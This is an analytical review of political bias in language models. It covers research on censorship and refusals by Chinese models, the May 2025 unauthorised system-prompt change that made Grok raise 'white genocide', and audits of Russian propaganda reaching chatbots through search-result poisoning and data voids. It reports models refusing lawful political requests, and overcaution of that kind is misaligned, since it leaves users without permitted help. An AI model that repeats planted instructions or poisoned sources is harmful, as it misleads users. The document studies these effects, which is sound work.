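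In the 2024 version of the paper, Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders. Because the two groups differed in both developer and language, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

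Differences between developers are easier to see among models from the same country, because the language stays the same. Google's Gemini described people associated with inclusion and sustainability relatively warmly, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was relatively favourable to supporters of China and Russia, and Alibaba's to supporters of the United States and Europe.

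The title again overstates the evidence, because Buyl and colleagues did not measure what the creators believe and say they did not try to identify causes. They suggest a commercial reason for the split between the Chinese models, since Baidu serves the domestic market while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well on international leaderboards. Each model also graded its own writing, so a difference between two models may come from the descriptions they wrote or from how generously they graded them.

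### Refusing, omitting and asserting

A model that declines to discuss a dissident gets no tone rating because there is no answer to rate, although the reader learns even less than from a hostile description.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. No non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

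An omission is harder for users to notice than a refusal because the answer looks complete. When asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" but did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Studies that count only refusals, such as *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine* (2025), exclude such answers by design.

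To measure omissions, researchers must decide what an answer should have contained. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) used agreement among models as the standard, counting an omission when a model left out an accusation or merit that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. By this measure, Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese politicians but often left out such details about them. The evidence is thin. For accusations and merits concerning serious crimes, the models agreed often enough to apply the test to only 9 of 57 figures born in China. Most of the models were also Western, so the test could count a different but defensible account as an omission.

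A model can also assert something false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship because they keep the truth from the reader. Noels and colleagues exclude invented answers because they consider companies unlikely to train a model to make things up. Both positions are reasonable for a single answer, which could result from a lack of knowledge, so the rates are better evidence. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, against 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 per cent, were no worse than the foreign models.

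Chinese law gives developers a reason to restrict answers. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release. Censored training text could also produce refusals, but Pan and Xu found that switching the language from Chinese to English changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes a general difference in quality or caution a less likely explanation. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least, but it also came from a university, so its low rate is only weak evidence that the rules caused the others' refusals.

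### Requests that differ only in place

A high refusal rate does not show what in a request leads a model to refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) investigated this by changing one detail at a time. Its 216 political requests came from an ordinary citizen and concerned lawful, peaceful activity on 18 issues. One set concerned a minimum-wage policy and changed only the location, which was Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or two invented towns. The table shows how often models refused in English.

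| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but it refused to do the same for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests for help with organising other people more often (59.7 per cent) than requests for research or writing that the user would do alone (32.6 per cent). The difference remained when the activity supported the government, with the models refusing 53.7 per cent of requests to organise in its favour and 23.6 per cent of requests to write in its favour. For non-political events such as a book drive, organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points.

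This resembles what earlier research found on Chinese social media, where censors left much criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could mobilise people. The models were less selective, refusing 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without mobilising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify such requests, three completed the task, and they correctly labelled the requests non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time, so the refusals don't come from an inability to tell criticism from mobilisation.

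All the real foreign places in the experiment, however, were in democracies. A cautious model, wherever it was built, might refuse to help organise a strike in Beijing because the user could be arrested. The American models also refused more often for China, which is consistent with this. But the difference was larger for the Chinese models, at 62 points against 23, which suggests that general caution is not the whole explanation. Requests set in Tehran or Minsk would show whether the Chinese models' refusals are specific to China or extend to protest under any authoritarian government.

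The result also depends on the language. In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and about foreign places shrank to about 20 points, partly because the models deflected more often, for example by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Such answers made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, and a simple count of refusals does not include them.

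Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern. Developers may make their models refuse too much because the law punishes them only for refusing too little, ordinary safety training may also affect how models handle political topics, or the training text may already contain the distinction.

### The change to Grok's instructions

In one case, the developer disclosed the cause. A chatbot usually runs with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, Grok's developer, xAI, said the unauthorised change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies. Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an xAI employee.

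Grok's replies to unrelated questions discussed the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within hours.

No retraining was involved, so the shift began when the instruction was added and could end as soon as it was removed. In effect, somebody typed in the kind of hidden instruction that Yan and colleagues had to plant through training examples. Users noticed because Grok raised the subject in reply to unrelated questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, many users would probably have taken the answers for Grok's usual view.

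The change was deliberate, but its purpose is unknown, and the description "unauthorised" comes from xAI. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to those responsible. The company promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. It also began to publish Grok's prompts, which it still lists among its public code repositories.

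### Accident, policy and legal pressure

Reviewing and publishing prompts can help against a rogue change by an insider, but these measures did not prevent the next failure. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update to code that feeds into Grok altered its behaviour on 7 July 2025. Some of its replies contained Nazi references. According to NDTV, the update was active for 16 hours and led Grok to mirror users' extremist posts. xAI said this was an accident and partly blamed an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts and urged xAI to update them automatically whenever it deploys a new one.

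Developers need tests before release and a quick way to undo an update to protect against accidents. The lean in reward models may also be an accident, since nobody appears to have chosen it, but it causes no sudden change that users would notice. Developers have to look for it, for example by having the reward model score paired statements before they use it in training.

Some leanings result from developers' policies. The developers of Teuken, a German model, set out to reflect European values better than models built mainly around English. Noels and colleagues found that Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when prompted about political figures from the United States and other developed countries. Testing for malfunctions won't lead developers to remove a leaning they want or accept, but disclosing it at least lets users choose another model. Buyl and colleagues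 prefer disclosure to legal requirements of neutrality, because whoever defines "neutral" can abuse the definition. Their argument is convincing as long as people have several good models to choose from, which is why they also want regulators to prevent monopolies.

Disclosure is less effective against legal pressure, because a Chinese company that published its list of forbidden subjects would still have to enforce it. Users can turn to models developed under other laws, or download an open-weight Chinese model and run it themselves. Running the model themselves avoids any filter on the company's servers, but refusals trained into the weights remain until someone trains them out.

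## Uniform and shifting answers without any change to the model

A model can appear to gain or lose a stance even when its weights and its developer's instructions don't change. At temperature zero, a model that slightly prefers one side gives the same verdict a hundred times in a row, which makes the preference look strong. The same model may argue for the other side if the question is reworded. Neither result is good evidence that anyone implanted a stance.

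### How temperature turns a preference into near-unanimity

The sampling temperature changes the probability of each option as follows:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i at a temperature of 1, T is the temperature the tester chooses, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose one word, "admirable" or "divisive", determines the direction of an answer about the invented Senator Vale, and the two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For other senators, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6.

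| Temperature | Favourable answers, Vale | Favourable answers, other senators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With the same weights, the concept-conditioned shift is 0.20 at a temperature of 1 and more than 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so even a preference of 51 to 49 gives the same verdict every time. A tester who ran the "before" round at 1 and the "after" round at 0.1 would record a large change in an unchanged model. Real answers involve drawing many words, so the effect is less regular, but an early word often commits the rest of the answer to one side.

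### Uniform answers at ordinary settings

Raising the temperature does not always restore variety to a model's answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered only B.

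On some of the tests, the model's top option was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a sampling temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting is 2.

The same thing happened with opinions. The researchers gave GPT-4o profiles of imaginary survey respondents and asked each question 50 times per profile. In 57 per cent of the combinations of profile and question, all 50 answers were identical. A real person might also repeat an answer 50 times, so it is more informative to pool the answers and compare them with real survey results. To match those results, 46 per cent of the model's answers would have had to change. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the spread of public opinion in one reply, that figure fell to 22 per cent. A model that always gives one opinion may therefore still have learned how common the others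 are.

Post-training seems largely responsible. Jang and colleagues used the same kind of measure on OLMo 2, whose developers published every stage of its training. The distance from the requested proportions was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining did not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more code in its pretraining scored 0.17, close to the base model's 0.20, while the assistant version scored 0.54.

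Uniform answers are therefore normal for a finished assistant and are suspicious only if the same model varies more on comparable subjects. The same applies to low semantic entropy, which means that repeated answers differ little in meaning.

### The pull towards an ideal

Sampling can also move the average answer. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's samples reflect both what is common and what the model treats as ideal. The drift from the common towards the ideal is called prescriptive pull.

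To isolate it, they invented a hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, averaging about 45, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. They then asked the model 100 times for each of three grading schemes to pick a sample number of hours.

| Best grades went to | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
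| Fewer hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Hours near the average | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 reported the average correctly under all three schemes, so the drift did not come from misreading the list. The theory predicts the direction of both movements but does not explain why the downward one was almost five times as large. The pull remained when Sivaprasad and colleagues tried other wordings, including explicit instructions against bias, which weakens the objection that asking the model to "pick" a number just after a list of grades invites a good number.

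They also tested 500 everyday quantities without supplying grades. For example, they asked GPT-4 in separate conversations for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and simply the number. Of the 444 quantities that gave usable results, the answer to the third question fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 (68 per cent), where chance would give half. This pull towards the ideal was stronger in assistant versions than in base models, at 78 against 73 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model, so post-training adds to one that pretraining had already produced. The pull's strength and direction were unrelated to those found in people (a correlation of −0.02).

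All these tests used numbers, so applying their results to political stances is an analogy, though a plausible one. If a model treats courage as part of what a dissident is, its answers about a particular dissident may be warmer on average than the typical text about that person. A low temperature would then make the praise uniform. An experiment with real public figures would have to establish how far the model's answers about each one differ from the typical text, which is much harder than averaging 100 numbers.

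### Loaded words, premises and the user's politics

A model's uniform answer to a question can change when the question is reworded. To measure this, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built POLI-SHIFT, a dataset covering ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and used it to test ten models in three ways.

One test swapped loaded terms. For example, a question about British military aid referred either to the Ukrainian government and Russia's "unprovoked invasion" or to the "Kiev regime" and Russia's "special military operation". Another test used different premises on the same topic, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration depresses wages. The third kept the survey question the same but put a short biography of the user before it.

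The researchers scored each answer's stance on a five-point scale. Across all ten models and both answer formats, opposing terms moved the stance by 0.74 points on average and opposing premises by 1.14. The table shows five of the models. The last column shows the gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives in the fixed-option format.

| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, free text | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, free text | User's politics |
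|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 0.61 |

No model was steady in every column. Of the seven open-weight models, Qwen reacted least to loaded terms but most to the user's politics. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is not in the table, shifted by only 0.16 points when the terms changed in multiple-choice questions, but by 1.79 points when the premise changed in free text. Averages over several models can also hide differences between them. On average, the three closed models seldom changed sides when the terms changed, but GPT-6 Luna did so in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs, while the other two did so in at most 0.9 per cent.

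The premise results need the most caution. The two claims about immigration can both be true, so agreeing with both is not a change of position. In about a fifth of the multiple-choice comparisons, the open-weight models on average agreed with both sides' statements, and these cases accounted for 38 per cent of the measured gap. In free text, the question was *how* immigration depresses wages, and a model that answers it will sound hostile to immigration. Such a result shows that the model goes along with a premise, which is a different weakness from changing its position.

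Swapping terms is a cleaner test but still imperfect, because "unprovoked" makes a claim about the war as well as naming it. The effect also varied by topic, from 0.28 points for immigration to 1.10 for the Israel-Palestine war.

In the biography test, the user's stated politics affected the answers far more than any other factor. For the open-weight models, stated politics accounted for 12 to 37 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while race, gender, age and education each accounted for less than 2 per cent. The models hardly responded to what stereotypes based on these traits might suggest.

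### Arguments supplied by the user

Users also argue with a model's answers. Kaur had GPT-4 write one argument for and one against each Political Compass statement. Four models rated the statements first without an argument and then with one, either in the same prompt or as a reply to their first answer. Kaur ran each setting ten times with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average rating, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), when the argument came as a reply.

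| Model | First answer | After an argument for | After an argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.67 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.29 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Mistral | −0.30 | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |

Three of the models went from disagreeing to agreeing, on average, after a single supporting argument. Some shift in response to a good argument is reasonable, but GPT-4 wrote these arguments about familiar disputes, so they probably contained little that wasn't already common in the models' training data.

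DeepSeek-R1's answers shifted only when the argument opposed the statement. The figures for this model need caution because the paper lists identical averages for both ways of presenting the argument but different average shifts.

The answers did not always move in the direction of the argument. When the opposing argument was in the same prompt, Llama's average rose from −0.31 to 0.07, towards the view that the argument attacked. Kaur's headline shifts ignore direction, so they include this movement and any random variation between runs. This makes them a better measure of how much the answers changed than of how closely they followed the argument.

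The answers hardly changed on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, or on whether anyone can "feel naturally homosexual". They changed easily on whether charity is better than social security and whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation. The same model can therefore have a firm stance on one subject and no real stance on another.

### Ten wartime claims in three languages

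The language of a question can affect the answer as much as its wording, as Waight and colleagues found when they compared Chinese and English answers about China. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested this with disputed claims about Russia's war in Ukraine. They compared the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with three models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. Lapa and MamayLM are meant for Ukrainian users and Saiga for Russian ones.

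The researchers put ten claims to each model in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The subjects included the annexation of Crimea, the "denazification" of Ukraine and the killings in Bucha. For each claim, the model had to divide 100 per cent between the internationally recognised account and the Russian state's version.

The detailed prompt told the model to act as a neutral historian and to list and rank the arguments before giving its percentages. The short prompt asked for about three sentences on each side.

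With the detailed prompt in Russian, Saiga gave the recognised account 78 per cent on average, MamayLM 77.5, Gemma 70 and Lapa 50.5. On the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Saiga gave the recognised account 95 per cent and Lapa 30. Their answers listed mostly the same facts, but Saiga's described the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as a legitimate school of history.

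Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", in which the Ukrainian model resists Russian disinformation least and the Russian model resists it most. The paradox depends on Lapa alone, because MamayLM, which also serves Ukrainian users, did as well as Saiga with this prompt. The researchers suggest that Lapa's training included little political argument or little Russian, but they did not examine the data. The result does show that a model's intended audience is a poor predictor of its stance.

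The language effect appears within each model, even though the model's weights don't change. With the detailed prompt, Lapa was about 10 points per claim below the four-model average in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 19 in Russian.

The format of the prompt could matter even more. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation or one people with the Russians, Gemma gave the "distinct nation" account 35 per cent with the detailed prompt and 75 per cent with the short one. But in its answer to the detailed prompt, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger, which contradicted the 35 per cent. A tester who recorded only the percentage would have reported that Gemma favoured the Kremlin's account.

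MamayLM's score in Russian shifted by nearly 90 points between the two prompts, but this is a total over ten claims, so the average shift was only about 9 points per claim. The score is also relative to the average of the four models, so part of the shift may come from a change in that average.

When asked about Crimea with the detailed prompt in Russian, all four models gave the recognised account exactly 75 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of legal documentation on the subject. That could explain it, but two of the models also produced identical text, which is a reason to check that the right model was running each time.

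### Which repetitions and rewordings count

Kamińska and Klynina ran every prompt five times and got identical percentages. They used a temperature of zero, so the repeats reproduced the same answer and could not show that the stance was stable.

At an ordinary temperature, repeats do measure how often a model gives an answer, but only for that wording. If a tester uses W wordings and repeats each one R times, the average has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about

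√( s_w² / W + s_r² / (W × R) )

where s_w is the typical variation between wordings and s_r the typical variation between repeats of the same wording. Extra repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose that, for hostile answers about Senator Vale, s_w is 0.20 and s_r is 0.45. A hundred repeats of one wording give an error of 0.205. Five repeats of 20 wordings also yield 100 answers, but the error is 0.063.

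This works only if the wordings represent the ways people actually ask. Twenty questions in the vocabulary of Vale's critics would all share the critics' slant. A tester needs matched pairs of questions that use each side's terms, and statements paired with their opposites to catch a habit of agreeing. Some questions should offer fixed options and others should allow free-text answers. Some prompts should present the user as Vale's supporter, some as her opponent, and some should leave out the user's politics. If the model serves several languages, the tester should run a separate round in each.

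The tester should also report the spread, because a model that agrees with everybody will average out near the centre. The free-text answers of Mistral Large, another model in the POLI-SHIFT study, differed by 2.21 points between opposing premises, and averaging the two sides would have hidden that difference.

The hardest test is to argue against the model's first answer, as Kaur did. If a model stays hostile to Vale even when the question uses her supporters' terms, the user claims to have voted for her and the prompt includes a good argument in her favour, the stance is stable. It is specific to her only if the model's answers about another senator change under the same treatment. Even then, the stance was not necessarily implanted, because the models Kaur tested gave equally stable answers about businesses that mislead the public.

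## Propaganda that reaches answers through web search

Kaur changed models' answers by adding an argument to the prompt. A web page can have the same effect when a chatbot uses retrieval, which means looking up documents, usually on the web, and drawing on them to write an answer. In that case, the user did not choose the argument and may never see it.

### How a page gets into an answer

Suppose a user asks whether the invented Senator Vale owns a villa in Cyprus. A chatbot with web search typically works as follows:

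1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
3. Software picks out the passages that best match the question and copies them into the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from the question and the passages together, usually with links to some of the pages.

Many systems find the best matches using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software computes an embedding for the question and one for each passage, then ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. The similarity formula is the same one Waight and colleagues used to match documents, but they applied it to counts of word sequences.

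A high score means the passage is on the same topic as the question, not that it is true. An invented story about the villa will therefore outrank an accurate profile of Vale that doesn't mention a villa.

Retrieval changes the distribution from which the model draws its answer, from P(answer | question) to P(answer | question, passages). The weights stay the same, but training has taught the model to write text that fits its input, so three passages describing a villa make "yes" more likely. The pages stop having an effect if they drop out of the search results.

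A propagandist also needs less text to influence answers through retrieval than through training. In training, 250 hostile documents would compete with everything else on the web about Vale, while in retrieval they compete only for the few places in the prompt. If 12 pages mention the villa and her opponents wrote all 12, every passage the model receives about it will be hostile. Such a subject is a data void, meaning it has few reliable pages and a search returns mostly what interested parties wrote.

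### Two meanings of "grooming"

"LLM grooming" means publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb it in training or cite it from search results. UTS (2025), a sceptical commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, treats the term as another name for data poisoning, whether the target is a chatbot's training or its search tool. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, distinguishes the two because poisoning search results works on the live web without changing the model.

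Text aimed at a model's training data has to get past the developer's filters, and in experiments by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning then removed most of its effect. Any effect that remains would last even after the original pages are gone. Text aimed at web search can affect answers within hours. A tester can often tell the two apart by switching off the search tool or by asking about a claim newer than the model's training data.

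On 20 October, during the 2026 US midterm campaign, a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's AI Overview and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation the next morning. Developers don't retrain models overnight, so the claim almost certainly came through search. Breaking news naturally creates a data void because reporters need time to check a story. The pages that AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation, so a reader who followed the links would not have learned where it came from.

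### The Pravda network and the 33 per cent figure

Most of the argument about grooming concerns the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly all from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cited the network. A claim can therefore reach a chatbot through a page with a much better reputation than the site that first published it.

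In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 of the network's false stories, using three wordings for each story, and collected 450 answers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 per cent. The Alliance for Securing Democracy took this as a sign that the network's articles had entered training data, but chatbots that can search the web could also have found the articles that way, so their answers alone cannot establish this.

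A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a far lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published by the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They typed 13 questions into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned false claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on the Pravda sites. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site.

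Few answers both linked to the network and repeated its claims. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the links came from Copilot. Of the 34 answers that linked to a Pravda site, only four used the link to support a falsehood. The other 30 could still do harm, because about a third of them presented the network's version as one side of "conflicting reports" and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

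Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, chose obscure ones that would get past safety filters, and mixed up repeated claims with flagged ones. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that researchers can obtain the prompts on request. The last objection seems inconsistent with the published breakdown, which counts debunked stories separately. The objection about obscure questions is the important one, but it also applies to most of the Harvard study's questions. That study used only 13 questions, so asking each one 32 times does little to make the 5 per cent figure more representative.

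### Gaps that somebody fills

All 34 links to Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions. Of these, 20 were in answers to questions matched to Pravda stories and 14 were in answers to NewsGuard's questions. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions, and that data voids are a likelier explanation for the pattern.

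This reasoning works against the training form of grooming but not the retrieval form, because anyone who floods the web to influence search results will succeed first where nobody else has written anything. The researchers themselves note that somebody may create a void artificially. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, likewise describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about how often it matters and whether anybody is targeting chatbots. Counting answers can't settle the second question, because it is about intent.

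The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses disinformation risks, tested the voids directly in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Its researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered or not covered at all. In 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims, Claude repeated the claim 70 per cent of the time and Mistral 71 per cent.

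The answers counted as "repeated" can be very different, though. For example, when the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation, while Mistral simply answered yes.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim (share of all answers) | 70% | 71% |
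| Flagged or contradicted it (share of repeats) | 60% | 20% |
| Presented it as true (share of repeats) | 28% | 48% |
| Presented it as true (share of all answers) | 20% | 34% |

The bottom row is the product of the first and third rows. Two models that look identical in the first row differ considerably in the bottom row, which comes closest to what people mean by a chatbot spreading propaganda.

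Mistral's answers also varied when the same question was repeated. Its eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from reporting no evidence of a Russian capture to stating the capture as fact. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, so the percentages are rough.

Demos, a British think tank, based its questions on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sham human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. The EU and the United States have both sanctioned the foundation. One of its claims is that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that Demos questioned five models in English, French and German. Miller, a co-author of the study, puts the total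 at 3,000 answers.

In 16.6 per cent of them, the model either endorsed the group's claims or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. In 52 per cent, the model rejected or debunked the claim in some way. The other 30.9 per cent discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source. Adding this last group to the first would give 47.5 per cent, but that figure would treat leaving out a warning as equivalent to repeating a lie.

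The companies' objections to the study are reasonable. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4.1 mini, since retired, was a model for developers and not the one behind ChatGPT. Mistral said its consumer product adds reasoning and checks that the raw model lacks. The results are therefore better evidence of what software built on cheap models might produce than of what most chatbot users see.

### Russian questions and Russian sources

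Data voids cannot explain the results of the largest count of citations. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian.

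These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise as the election approached, so the researchers blame how the assistants select sources rather than a coordinated campaign. A search in Russian favours pages in Russian, and state outlets publish a lot of the free news in that language. The Russian-language rate was 20.9 per cent during Sweden's election the same year, so the problem isn't limited to Latvia, though Latvia's Russian-language media seem to make it worse.

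The figure of 34.6 per cent measures exposure to sources, not falsehood, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual. A link to the Russian foreign ministry is also appropriate in an answer about the ministry's position. However, the assistants rarely identified such sources as state-affiliated, so readers often could not tell whose account they were getting.

FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, counts citations because researchers can measure them directly, and anybody can check a link. But the count misses sources that a model uses without linking to. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, and its researchers had to read the answers to work out where the content came from.

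The wording of the questions also affects citations. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank in London, questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages. ISD found that almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, about twice the rate for English answers in the Latvian study. Some of the 300 questions were deliberately slanted, and those slanted in Russia's favour drew more of these citations. The Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe* adds that the set included openly manipulative prompts, which few ordinary users would write.

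### Lower rates in a much larger sample

In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated questions with a program instead of picking them by hand. The program samples documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then writes questions from both. They separately measured whether an answer reproduced an argument from the propaganda, whether it gave the Kremlin's view of events without correcting it, and whether it cited a known propaganda outlet.

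*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, covers five leading models, 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 answers, or about three per question from each model. It reports that fewer than 10 per cent of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the question came from the propaganda itself, and that the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. When the models did present the Kremlin's perspective, they cast doubt on it more than half the time. No model did best on every measure. Gemini cited no Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

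Greene and Shapiro think earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. Asking too few questions makes a rate uncertain, but doesn't by itself make it high. The choice of questions is a better explanation, and the gap between propaganda-based and ordinary questions in their data supports it. But it can't explain the whole difference between NewsGuard's 33.5 per cent and Greene and Shapiro's figure of under 10 per cent, since both come from questions about Kremlin narratives. The models had also changed between the two studies, and the teams selected, worded and scored their questions differently.

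The table shows the figure from each audit that comes closest to measuring whether the answer passed on the claim. The Latvian study is missing because it counted sources instead.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | Passed on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 450 | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, mostly on obscure claims | 416 | 5% |
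| Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | 16.6% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 per model | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and ordinary news | nearly 90,000 | under 10% |

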